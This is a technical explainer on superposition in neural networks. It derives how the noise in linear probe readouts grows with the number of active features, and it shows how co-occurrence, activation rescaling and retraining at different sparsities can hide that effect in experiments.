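# Does readout noise grow with the number of active features? A test of superposition for linear probes and steering

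## What superposition predicts about linear readouts

Superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network can represent far more properties of its input than it has internal dimensions, because only a few of those properties are present at any one time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks, but wrote that it was very unclear how much of it carries over to real ones. Much of interpretability, which tries to explain what the numbers inside a network stand for, has since built on the idea.

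Properties that share dimensions interfere with one another, so a measurement of one also contains a little of the others. The measurement should therefore become less accurate as more properties are present at once.

### Activations, features and the tools that read them

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation. The length of the list is the layer's width, d, and a typical value is 4,096. Researchers talk about directions because the list can be treated as an arrow in a space of d dimensions.

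A feature is a property of the input, such as "is in French", that the network represents with some strength. The usual assumption is that each feature j has its own direction, the representation vector a_j, and that the activation is the sum of the vectors of all active features, each scaled by its strength. For example, the sentence "Quel fromage préfères-tu ?" (which cheese do you prefer?) is in French, is about food, and is a question. If these were its only active features, each with strength 1, its activation would be a_French + a_food + a_question. A real sentence has many more features, and how many depends partly on how one counts them, since "a French question about food" could be one feature or three.

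To find out whether a model represents French, a researcher can collect sentences in French and in other languages, record the activations, and fit a probe. The probe is a vector b_French whose dot product with the activation (multiply matching entries, then add) is high for French and low for everything else. Any estimate made from one dot product, possibly plus a constant, is a linear readout. To push the model's output towards French, the researcher can instead add a steering vector to the activation while the model runs. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts that researchers have both probed and steered.

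Unlike these two tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need anyone to name the feature in advance. It is a second model, trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers use it to estimate which features are active. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million were in use. It warns that such figures describe the dictionary and are not counts of the model's features, since many entries may overlap.

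### Why directions overlap, and when that matters

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions. If the number of features, m, is larger than d, some directions must overlap, meaning that their dot product is not zero. Superposition is plausible because these overlaps can be small. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

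The overlaps cannot be arbitrarily small, though. A classical bound, which Shi and colleagues set out, implies that the root-mean-square overlap between m unit vectors in d dimensions is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). For a million features in 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.016, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Rearranging the vectors can shift overlap from some pairs to others, but it cannot bring the root-mean-square below this bound. An overlap of 0.016 between two features is harmless, so any problem would come from many such overlaps adding up.

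How many add up depends on the input. Write z_j for the strength of feature j. The readout of feature i is then

b_i · activation = z_i (b_i · a_i) + the sum, over all other features j, of z_j (b_i · a_j).

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference that other features add to the readout. An inactive feature has z_j = 0, so it adds no interference, however much its direction overlaps with the probe. A model could store a million features without making the French readout worse, as long as nearly all of them were inactive in the sentence. This is why the theory depends so heavily on sparsity, meaning a low feature density k (the number of features active at once).

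Suppose that b_French has a dot product of 1 with a_French, 0.2 with a_food and −0.1 with a_question. (These overlaps are far larger than 0.016, to make the arithmetic visible.)

| Sentence | Active features | French readout |
|---|---|---|
| "Il pleut." (It is raining.) | French | 1.0 |
| "J'aime le fromage." (I like cheese.) | French, food | 1.2 |
| "Quel fromage préfères-tu ?" | French, food, question | 1.1 |
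| "I like cheese." | food | 0.2 |
| "Which cheese do you prefer?" | food, question | 0.1 |

Probe readings on the English sentences are not zero, because even one feature active on its own produces a faint false reading on the probes for other features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same observation and argues that a network computing with overlapping features must have some way of correcting these false readings.

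In the French rows, turning the statement about cheese into a question adds a feature but moves the readout closer to 1, because the two contributions have opposite signs and partly cancel. For any one sentence, the interference is a fixed number, and an extra feature may raise or lower it. The interference becomes noise only across many sentences whose other features differ, and the prediction is about that variation.

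### Linear representation and linear accessibility

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "the model represents French linearly." Linear representation is the claim that activations are weighted sums of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature has some probe vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's strength, to within a chosen error, on every input under consideration. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a benefit of linear representation, writing that a linear representation makes features "linearly accessible" to the next layer.

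With few features, a probe can avoid interference even if the features' representation vectors overlap. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a probe for "cat" can still be perfect if it is perpendicular to a_happy. It need not point along a_cat. Interference therefore depends on the overlap between a feature's probe vector and the other features' representation vectors. When the number of features m exceeds the number of dimensions d, there are not enough dimensions for every probe to be perpendicular to every other feature's representation vector.

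Garg and colleagues then show that a layer width of order k log(m/k) is enough if any decoding method is allowed, including one that searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the activation. If the decoder must be linear and work for every possible combination of k features, the width must grow almost as fast as k². This holds even if the decoder adds a constant and a threshold, as a yes-or-no probe does. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that with a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. The typical width of 4,096 is between the two.

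Those numbers are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because they come from formulas that hold only up to an unspecified constant, which the calculation sets to one. A guarantee for every combination also has to cover the worst one, in which all the overlaps add in the same direction. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that a width proportional to k log m is sufficient for a typical combination when the directions are placed randomly. A model with well under 20,000 dimensions can therefore still have probes that work nearly all the time.

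A linear probe can score poorly on a feature that is present and usable. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. A decoder that keeps only the positive part of the activation reads the first feature correctly unless both are active, which is rare if the features are rare. The best linear readout explains exactly half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are.

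A high probe score is also limited evidence. It shows that a feature can be read out linearly on the inputs tested, which is weaker than showing that the activation is a sum of feature directions. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two known coordinates through a network with random, untrained weights. A width of about 100 was enough for a linear readout to recover both coordinates almost perfectly. But in wide versions of the same network, a linear function of the coordinates explained only about a fifth of the variation in the activations. The rest was curvature, which the probe did not detect.

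### The prediction, and three things to vary

Superposition predicts that the readout of a feature should become noisier as the number of other active features grows, if the width, the directions and the strengths of the features stay the same.

A readout is noisier, in the sense used here, when it varies more among inputs with the same label. French sentences would differ more from one another in their French readout, and so would English ones. The separation S is a better measure than this raw variation. It is the gap between the average readout with and without the feature, divided by the spread among inputs with the same label. Raw variation can mislead because many networks rescale each activation to a standard length, which shrinks the interference in activations with many active features. Vompa points out that this rescaling changes nothing of substance, since it shrinks the signal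 by the same factor. Superposition predicts that S falls as k rises.

An experimenter who wants to test this can vary the density itself, but two other things tend to change along with it.

One is *which* other features are active. Suppose every test sentence is about food. The overlaps in the table then raise every French readout by 0.2, for French and English sentences alike. This offset shifts the average but doesn't change the spread or the separation. It can still cause errors if the researcher set the probe's threshold on sentences about something else, and someone looking only at the error rate could easily mistake it for an effect of density. Refitting the constant removes the offset.

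The prediction also depends on co-occurrence, or which features tend to appear together. In its simple form, it assumes that the other features are unrelated to the one being read, but in real text they are often related. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can arrange related features so that their interference helps. For example, an active "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", which is usually correct. In such cases, an extra active feature can improve the readout.

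Co-occurrence can also mislead the person who fits the probe. If all the French sentences in the training set are about food, the probe may learn to detect food instead of French. It would then do well on similar sentences but fail on a French contract. Barin-Pacela and colleagues test for this problem by training on some pairs of features and testing on a pair that never appeared together. Steering vectors can have the same problem. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up whatever else co-occurred in them.

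A long paragraph has more active features than a short sentence, but it also covers different topics, and its features occur together because they are related. Most convenient comparisons change all three of these at once. If a probe does worse on long paragraphs, that alone does not show that the number of active features is the cause.

### Interference as a defence of linear claims

The prediction is worth testing for its own sake, but it has become more important because researchers often use interference to explain models' errors. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) attributes a model's errors in combining concepts to interference between directions that are not perpendicular. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) uses interference to explain why models get facts wrong, and says that the amount of interference depends on the number of active competitors. It describes this account as inspired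 by superposition rather than derived from it, and notes that the data are consistent with its formula but do not rule out others.

Probes and SAEs both do badly on new combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that interference can explain this even if the features are stored as directions. They write that the failures of SAEs are "not an indictment of the superposition hypothesis", and that a linear probe should be expected to fail under superposition even when the representation is perfectly linear. Their tests on synthetic data are good evidence that this can happen. A decoder that was given the true directions, and that solved for the active features afresh on each input, reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on unseen combinations. A linear probe reached only 0.83 on the smaller problems, so it failed to recover information that was present in the representation.

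But they had constructed those activations as sums of feature directions, so linear representation was true by design. Whether language models represent features linearly is in dispute. If researchers count working probes as evidence for linear representation but readily attribute failed ones to interference, the claim can become very hard to refute.

Interference from superposition should leave a particular pattern in readout errors. It disappears when no other feature is active, and for unrelated features it should grow as more of them become active. A rival explanation, that the feature does not lie along a single direction, predicts errors even without other active features. For example, Shi and colleagues describe evidence that some models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. A probe with one direction cannot read a position on a circle, so it would fail even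 if the day were the only active feature. An error that is equally common whether few or many features are active is therefore unlikely to come from interference, whether or not features are represented linearly.

Checking for the pattern requires knowing k. This is easy in synthetic data, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues vary k. As they acknowledge, nobody knows what the features in real activations are, how many exist or how many are active on a given input.

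## How readout noise depends on the number of active features

If feature directions are random and the active features are equally strong, the noise in a linear readout has a variance of about k/d, where k is the number of active features and d is the width. The separation S is then about √(d/k), so it halves each time k quadruples. Real activations depart from these assumptions. Most of the departures change how one should count the active features, but a few can hide the growth in noise from an experimenter who measures the wrong quantity.

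### The law for random directions

The readout of feature i is the sum of the signal, z_i (b_i · a_i), and the interference, which is the sum of z_j (b_i · a_j) over all other features j. Suppose every representation vector has length 1 and points in a random direction, every active feature has strength 1, and the probe for feature i is the feature's own representation vector. Suppose also that the other features are unrelated to feature i. The signal is then 1 when feature i is active and 0 when it is not. The average readout therefore differs by 1 between the two cases, so S is 1 divided by the spread of the interference.

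The interference is a sum of k overlaps. If we rotate the axes so that the probe lies along the first one, its overlap with a_j is the first entry of a_j. In a random direction, this entry is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages zero. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and all entries have the same distribution, so the square of the first entry averages 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore 1/√d, which in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016.

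Overlaps with different features are independent, so their variances add. The interference from k active features therefore has variance k/d and standard deviation √(k/d). The standard deviation grows with √k rather than k because the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel.

A sum of many small independent contributions is close to a normal distribution, which gives the error rate as well. A threshold halfway between the two averages is S/2 spreads away from each of them. For a width of 4,096:

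| Active features (k) | Spread | Separation (S) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 12.8 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 0.16 | 6.4 | 0.07% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 5.5% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of this effect. Between 25 and 100 active features, the separation halves, but accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.93%, a drop too small to detect with most test sets. Between 100 and 400, the separation halves again, and the probe misclassifies one input in 18. Someone who plotted accuracy alone might think interference sets in suddenly at a few hundred active features.

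The law is not only an approximation. For directions with normally distributed entries, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, prove that once the activation is known, the readouts of inactive features are independent normal variables with mean zero. Their variance is the squared length of the activation divided by d, and that squared length averages k. Vompa ran simulations with 2 to 24 active features, up to 4,096 stored features and widths from 64 to 512. Failure rates calculated from a normal distribution came close to the observed ones wherever failures were rare. (Vompa also separates two cases that the law runs together: an inactive feature receives interference from all k active features and an active one from the other k − 1. This matters only when k is very small.)

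### Better arrangements of the directions

A trained network need not use random directions, and it might seem that it could lower the noise by spreading them out more carefully. When features only slightly outnumber dimensions, it can. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, combine the smallest possible average squared overlap with the number and strength of the active features. In the notation used here, their formula is

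noise variance = (k/d) × (mean squared strength) × (m − d)/(m − 1).

The last factor corrects for a good arrangement. It is zero when m = d, because every feature can then have its own perpendicular direction. With twice as many features as dimensions, it is about one half, which raises S by a factor of 1.4. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.996, so the best possible arrangement has 0.4% less noise variance than a random one.

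The number of stored features, m, therefore hardly matters once it is well above the width. This makes the law easier to test, since nobody knows m for a real model.

Even a feature's overlap with its closest neighbour depends only weakly on m. The chance that a random overlap exceeds some value t falls roughly as exp(−dt²/2), so the largest of m overlaps is about √(2 ln m / d). In 4,096 dimensions, a typical feature's overlap with its closest neighbour is about 0.08 among a million random directions and only about 0.11 among a trillion. Width matters much more. The closest-neighbour overlap would be about 0.16 for 100,000 features in 768 dimensions, but about 0.08 for ten trillion in 8,192. A careful arrangement can move the closest pairs further apart, but it can't do much to reduce the average squared overlap, which determines the noise.

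In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured how close 40 published sets of directions from trained models come to the minimum. Of these sets, 24 came from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the internal weights of a hybrid language model. For each set, they divided the average squared interference that remains under the best linear readout by the theoretical minimum. Random directions gave ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, while the published sets all did worse, with ratios from 1.006 to 1.20. Even the highest ratio, from a middle layer of the model Qwen3-8B, would lower S by only 9%.

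The excess seems to come from what the models learned. Autoencoders that other researchers trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one of the models had ratios of at most 1.0065. But an autoencoder's directions are only estimates of a model's features, and the calculation weights common and rare features equally.

We also can't infer much about any particular feature from an average close to the minimum. Borobia and colleagues give an extreme case in which each of d perpendicular directions is used for several features. This reaches the minimum exactly, but no readout of any kind could distinguish two features that share a direction. The k/d law describes the average probe, and a probe whose feature has a close neighbour can do far worse whenever that neighbour is active.

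### Typical inputs and worst-case inputs

The law applies to inputs whose active features are selected at random. Garg and colleagues derive much larger widths, which grow almost as fast as k², for a decoder that must work for every selection of active features.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose again that there are a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and that French is not active. A hundred randomly chosen features give the French probe a reading with a spread of 0.16 around zero. The hundred features with the largest positive overlaps would give it a reading of about 6, six times what French itself produces. As few as eight well-chosen features would push the reading past the threshold of 0.5. Eight random features would essentially never do so, because 0.5 is more than 11 spreads from zero.

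A width of order k² log m is sufficient. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features cannot add more than ε to any readout, even if all their contributions have the same sign. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2), and there are fewer than m²/2 pairs. A width of (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) therefore keeps all overlaps below μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting μ = ε/k makes this width grow as k², because overlaps shrink only as 1/√d.

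Showing that no other arrangement does much better is harder, particularly since the probes need not point along the representation vectors. Garg and colleagues consider the table of all products b_i · a_j. Accurate readouts require entries near 1 on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. But the table has rank at most d, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most d of them. A theorem by Noga Alon rules out such a table when the rank is low, because some entry off the diagonal must exceed ε/k in size.

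One large entry would cause little error, so the proof needs many of them in the same row. Alon's theorem also applies to any part of the table that covers about m/4k features, so every group of that size contains at least one interfering pair. Turán's theorem, which limits how many links a network can have without containing a fully linked group of a given size, then limits the number of non-interfering pairs. Enough pairs remain that some probe must have at least 2k interfering features. At least k of those shift its reading in the same direction, and an input on which exactly those k are active violates the guarantee.

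For random directions, both kinds of guarantee have explicit constants. The table below applies them to a million features, with an allowed error of 0.5 in any readout, a 99% chance of success and no noise other than interference. The middle column uses Vompa's bound for a single combination of active features, and the last column uses the construction by Garg and colleagues.

| Active features (k) | Width sufficient for one given combination | Width sufficient for every combination |
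|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,500 | about 26,000 |
| 100 | about 15,000 | about 2.6 million |

The last entry is larger than the number of features. With that many dimensions, each feature could have its own, so this construction gives no useful guarantee for 100 active features. The earlier estimate of about 20,000 dimensions for the same case came from the lower bound, so the true requirement could be anywhere in a wide range.

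Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find the same contrast by a different method. They ask when a linear readout with a threshold identifies exactly the right set of active features. For well-spread directions, it succeeds on almost all inputs with up to about d/log m active features. It succeeds on every input only if that number stays below about √d, even when all pairs of directions overlap equally. For random directions, this second limit drops to about √(d/log m).

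Nonlinear decoding avoids the k² scaling because the decoder infers which features caused the interference instead of treating it as noise. If it identifies food and question as active, it accounts for their contributions to the French readout. This method only requires that different sparse combinations of features produce different activations.

Sparsity is essential here too. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by storing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red and a medium salmon then map to the same point, so no decoder can tell them apart. Only the salmon uses all three colours, so if at most two can be active at once, the point must be the dark red.

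### Reading many features at once

An error rate of 0.07% is excellent for one probe on a balanced test set, but much less impressive when someone reads all million features from the same activation. With 100 features active, about 690 inactive features would also cross the midpoint threshold, so most of the features reported as active would be false alarms. Similarly, if a single probe detects a feature that is active on one input in 10,000, false alarms outnumber correct detections by about seven to one.

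Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67 removes most of the false alarms, leaving about 9, but causes about 2 of the 100 active features to be missed. Li and colleagues show how much the threshold can matter for a network that computes something from its features. In their main example, the network must report for every pair of features whether both are active. If k is small compared with m, the expected number of errors vanishes at a width of about 16 k log m with a midpoint threshold and about 4 k log m with the best threshold.

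They also find that errors cluster. Many outputs depend on the same few readouts, so one bad readout can cause many errors on the same input, while most other inputs have none. The required width therefore halves, to about 8 k log m and 2 k log m, if all outputs need only be correct with high probability. All of these widths are proportional to k because the noise variance is.

### Unequal strengths and rescaled activations

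When the active features differ in strength, each adds its squared strength divided by d to the noise variance, so the k in the law becomes the sum of the squared strengths. Guo and colleagues use strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, whose squares average 4/3, so the noise variance is a third higher than k/d. Rare, very strong features have a much larger effect. A single feature of strength 10 adds as much variance as a hundred features of strength 1, so counting active features can give a badly misleading estimate of the noise.

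When the directions are nearly perpendicular, the sum of squared strengths is roughly the squared length of the activation. The spread of a readout is then about the activation's length divided by √d, as in the exact result by Li and colleagues. We can estimate this spread without identifying any features, but the estimate is too high if part of the activation is the same on every input, because that part adds length without adding noise.

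Many language models rescale every activation to length √d before the next layer uses it. For a probe of length 1, the spread of the interference is then about 1 however many features are active. The signal falls as more features become active, from 12.8 with 25 active features to 6.4 with 100 and 3.2 with 400. The separations are the same as before rescaling.

A researcher who plotted only the raw noise of rescaled activations would therefore see a flat line, and might mistake it for evidence against superposition. A fixed threshold can also mislead. Suppose the researcher uses inputs with 25 active features to set the threshold at 6.4, halfway between 0 and 12.8. With 100 active features, the average reading of an input that has the feature is also 6.4, so the probe misses half of them. A new threshold would bring the error rate back down to 0.07%. Density does cause the extra errors, but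 nearly all of them occur because the signal shrinks and the old threshold no longer fits.

Readouts contain other noise besides interference. Shi and colleagues split a linear readout into the signal, the interference and a residual, which is the part of the activation that the features do not explain. If the residual is independent of the features, the variances add, and the noise variance is a constant plus k/d. Suppose the constant is 0.02, about as much as 80 features would contribute. Going from 25 to 100 active features then raises the noise variance by a factor of 1.7 instead of 4. The prediction to test is therefore that noise variance rises linearly, by 1/d for each additional active feature of strength 1. The intercept of this line is not evidence about superposition. A network that removes interference between layers would have a flatter line.

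### Features that occur together

So far the other features have been a random selection, independent of one another. Two formulas cover the more general case. In a given context, interference shifts the average readout by

offset = the sum, over all other features j, of E[z_j | context] (b_i · a_j),

where E[z_j | context] is the average strength of feature j in that context. The variance of the interference around this shifted average is

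variance = b_iᵀ A Cov(z) Aᵀ b_i,

where A is the matrix whose columns are the other features' representation vectors, and Cov(z) records how their strengths vary together among inputs with the same context and label. The formula for the variance contains two kinds of terms. Each feature contributes its own variance times its squared overlap with the probe, as in the simple law. Each pair of features adds a term that is positive if the two tend to occur together and push the readout in the same direction, and negative if they occur together and push in opposite directions.

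A feature that is active on every input in a context has no variance, so it contributes to the offset and adds no noise. Suppose each input has 400 active features, but 300 of them are the same on every input because all the inputs are, say, contracts by the same law firm. Those 300 features shift the readout by a fixed amount, typically about 0.27 in either direction. Only the other 100 produce noise, with a spread of 0.16, so the separation is 6.4, the same as if k were 100.

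With a threshold refitted to these contracts, the probe makes errors on 0.07% of inputs. With the original threshold of 0.5 and a shift of +0.27, it gives a false alarm on about 7% of the inputs that lack the feature. If the researcher uses one threshold for inputs pooled from many contexts, each with its own 300 constant features, the offsets vary between contexts and act as noise. The error rate is then 5.5%, the same as with 400 freely varying features.

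Adding the same long passage to every test input raises the number of active features but should hardly raise the noise, because the added features produce noise only if they differ between inputs.

Drawing active features from a small pool causes a milder version of the same problem. If an experimenter always draws 100 active features from the same 200, each feature in the pool is active half the time. Half of the expected k/d then appears as an offset that stays the same across inputs, and only the other half appears as spread.

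Co-occurrence among features that vary need not increase readout noise. Suppose the 100 active features come in ten groups of ten, and the members of each group always appear together. Each group then behaves like a single feature whose vector is the sum of its members' vectors. If those ten vectors are nearly perpendicular, their sum has a squared length of about 10, so the ten groups produce a noise variance of about 100/4,096, the same as for 100 independent features.

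The noise rises if features that occur together also have similar directions. With an overlap of 0.3 between members of the same group, the squared length of the sum is 37 instead of 10, and the separation falls from 6.4 to 3.3. Prieto and colleagues found that related features have overlapping directions in small networks, although the interference among those features can be useful. For a probe that reads something unrelated, the group is one large source of noise.

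These formulas depend only on variances and covariances. Borobia and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the total squared error of a readout: if two distributions of feature strengths have the same average squares and products, every linear readout has the same expected error from interference under both. The error *rate* can still differ. Ten large groups produce a less smooth distribution than a hundred small features, so the normal approximation behind the 0.07% and 5.5% figures becomes less reliable.

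### What a trained probe can cancel

The derivation used a feature's own representation vector as its probe. A trained probe can point in a different direction, and how much it gains by doing so depends on how many features cause the noise.

If all m features are equally common and independent, the best linear probe for a feature has almost no advantage over the feature's own representation vector. Borobia and colleagues calculate the smallest total squared overlap with the other features that a probe can have if it responds to feature i with strength 1. This minimum is 1/h_i − 1, where h_i, the feature's leverage, is a number between 0 and 1 that is low when other features crowd the same dimensions. The leverages of all features must add up to d, the number of dimensions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the average leverage is about 0.004, which gives a minimum of about 243.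 Using the feature's own representation vector as the probe gives about 244.

This is consistent with a result from Shi and colleagues that appears to contradict it. They report that for the best-spread arrangements of directions, the optimal linear readout has a squared error m/d times smaller than a readout along the features' own vectors, which is a factor of 244 in the example. The optimal probe for these arrangements is the feature's own vector multiplied by d/m, so it shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor and leaves the separation unchanged. Nearly every estimate ends up close to zero, which reduces squared error when the interference is much larger than the signal.

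Training can reduce readout noise because real features are not equally common. Suppose that a few hundred common features account for much of the interference in the training data. A probe can be perpendicular to n of them, which uses up n dimensions. For all other features, it behaves like a probe in a space of d − n dimensions, and each active one adds about 1/(d − n) to the noise variance.

Cancelling 400 familiar features in 4,096 dimensions leaves 3,696 dimensions. If 60 of the 100 active features on a typical input are familiar, only the other 40 still interfere, and the separation rises from 6.4 to 9.6. If none is familiar, the separation falls slightly, to 6.1. The strategy cannot extend to anywhere near a million features, because cancelling just 4,000 would leave only 96 dimensions to limit interference from all the rest. A real probe also has to estimate the directions to avoid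 from limited training examples, so it is less effective than this calculation assumes.

A trained probe can therefore have much less noise than k/d on text that resembles its training data, and adding more of the familiar features may not raise the noise at all. Each unfamiliar feature still adds 1/3,696 to the variance, slightly more than the 1/4,096 it would have added without training.

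## Toy autoencoders with independent and with co-occurring features

Small artificial networks are useful for checking these formulas because the experimenter defines the features and so knows which ones are active. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks mostly on independent features. Prieto and colleagues used words from Wikipedia articles, which occur together as they do in ordinary text. Neither group measured how a trained network's readouts change as the number of active features rises, which testing the prediction would require. But their results show two ways an experiment on density can mislead. Retraining a network at each density changes its directions, and features that usually occur together can improve each other's readouts.

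### Independent features and the ReLU readout

Each network is an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower layer. The input is a list of feature strengths, each of which is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network adds up the representation vectors of the active features, scaled by their strengths, to get an activation with d entries. To read feature i back, it takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's representation vector, a_i, adds a constant (the bias) and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU). The probe vector is therefore the same as the representation vector, and the readout is linear up to the ReLU. Training adjusts the vectors and biases to reduce the squared error, with more weight on features that the experimenters declared important.

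The simplest demonstration has five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. With 0% sparsity, so that every feature is always active, the network stores the two most important features in perpendicular directions and does not store the other three. With 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two perpendicular pairs, and the two vectors in each pair point in opposite directions. With 90% sparsity, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

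None of this happens without the ReLU. A purely linear autoencoder stores the d most important features and nothing else, at every sparsity. To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues write the error of a linear network, with I_i for the importance of feature i, roughly as

the sum over i of I_i (1 − |a_i|²)² + the sum over all pairs i ≠ j of I_j (a_i · a_j)².

The first sum falls when the network stores another feature. The second rises with every overlap, whether positive or negative, and in a linear network this increase outweighs the benefit of storing more than d features. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error as long as only one feature is active, because the inactive feature's reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove the effect of small positive overlaps too. The bias also lowers the readings of active features, and the trained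 networks compensate with slightly longer vectors.

In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, features usually formed opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsities. Triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons appeared at other sparsities. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

The k/d law still holds on average for opposite pairs, but the noise is distributed differently. Suppose the network stores 60 features in 30 dimensions, and k of them are active with strength 1. Only a feature's partner interferes with it, and the partner is active on about k/60 of inputs. The overlap is −1, so the noise variance is also about k/60, or k/(2d), as the formula for the best possible arrangement predicts. Nearly all readings are exact and a few are wrong by a whole unit, whereas in a wide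 network with random directions every reading is slightly off.

### Two features that share one dimension

In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, an opposite pair of features shares a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. Suppose the features are independent and each is active with probability p and strength 1. The activation is then z₁ − z₂.

| Active features | Probability | Activation | ReLU readout of feature 1 | ReLU readout of feature 2 |
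|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only feature 1 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| only feature 2 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, because the two features cancel and both readouts are zero. An error therefore has probability p², which is one input in 10,000 if each feature is active on 1% of inputs. The mean squared error for feature 1 is p² and the feature's variance is p(1 − p), so the readout leaves p/(1 − p) of the variance unexplained, or about 1%.

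A linear decoder cannot discard the negative readings. Its best estimate of z₁ is p + (z₁ − z₂)/2. The two features have equal variance, so each contributes half of the activation's variance, and the best linear readout explains only half of the variance of z₁. Making both features rarer does not raise this fraction, because the interference and the variance of feature 1 shrink in the same proportion.

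A linear probe can still be useful here. Most probes are used for yes-or-no classification, and a probe that classifies feature 1 as present whenever the activation exceeds 0.5 is right in every row but the last, just like the ReLU. The average reading differs by 1 between inputs with and without feature 1, and the spread is √(p(1 − p)). The separation S is therefore 10 when p is 1% and 3.3 when p is 10%, while the explained variance is one half in both cases.

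In this example, an experimenter who made all features more common together and reported only explained variance would see no effect of density. They would see the effect if they kept the tested feature's frequency fixed and made only the other feature more common.

Sharing a dimension gives a total squared error of 2p². Giving the dimension to feature 1 and always outputting zero for feature 2 gives an error of p, so sharing is better when p is below one half. If the network outputs the average of feature 2 instead of zero, the threshold drops to one third. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance, and found abrupt switches among dropping a feature, sharing the dimension and giving a feature its own dimension.

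### Changing the sparsity changes the network

Elhage and colleagues vary the sparsity during training, so each point in these sweeps is a different network. Retraining at each density can give the opposite result from testing one fixed network across densities.

The example with five features in two dimensions shows this. The table gives the spread of the interference in the readout of the most important feature, before adding the bias and applying the ReLU, assuming all stored vectors have length 1.

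| Sparsity of the inputs | Average number of active features | Spread, network retrained at this sparsity | Spread, pentagon network kept fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0% | 5 | 0 | 0.35 |

With retraining, the noise vanishes when all five features are active, because the network has dropped three of them and stored the other two at right angles. No probe can read the three dropped features, so the lack of noise in this readout doesn't show that density is harmless. In the fixed network, the noise rises throughout, but by less than expected from the tenfold increase in active features, because features that are always active vary only in strength. Much of their effect is a constant offset, which is −0.5 in the bottom row.

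Networks with many more features also drop some of them. Guo and colleagues trained autoencoders on m = 10,000 equally common and equally important features, of which k = 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of ordinary length and the rest had vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Above a critical width, all the feature vectors had similar lengths. The critical width grows roughly as k log(m/k), so a network retrained on denser data may fall below it and start dropping features. A dropped feature causes no interference even when it is active.

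The total error that Guo and colleagues measured mixes two effects. Well below the critical width, it grows in proportion to k, because most of it comes from features that the network does not store. Well above the critical width, it grows roughly as k², because there are more active features to misread and each receives more interference. The total error does not measure the noise in a single readout in either case.

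Later studies have reused training sparsity to control the amount of superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) does so with 100 features in 20 dimensions, to study small changes to an input that cause large errors. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) retrained the same kind of network at sparsities between 78% and 90%, leaving out sparsities of 70% and below, where the networks drop most features. Elimadi's inputs keep only feature strengths above the sparsity threshold, so denser inputs also have somewhat weaker features.

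Varying the density of the data is a reasonable way to get networks with more or less overlap. But the overlap increases as the data become sparser, so low density does not imply low interference. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to small changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed.

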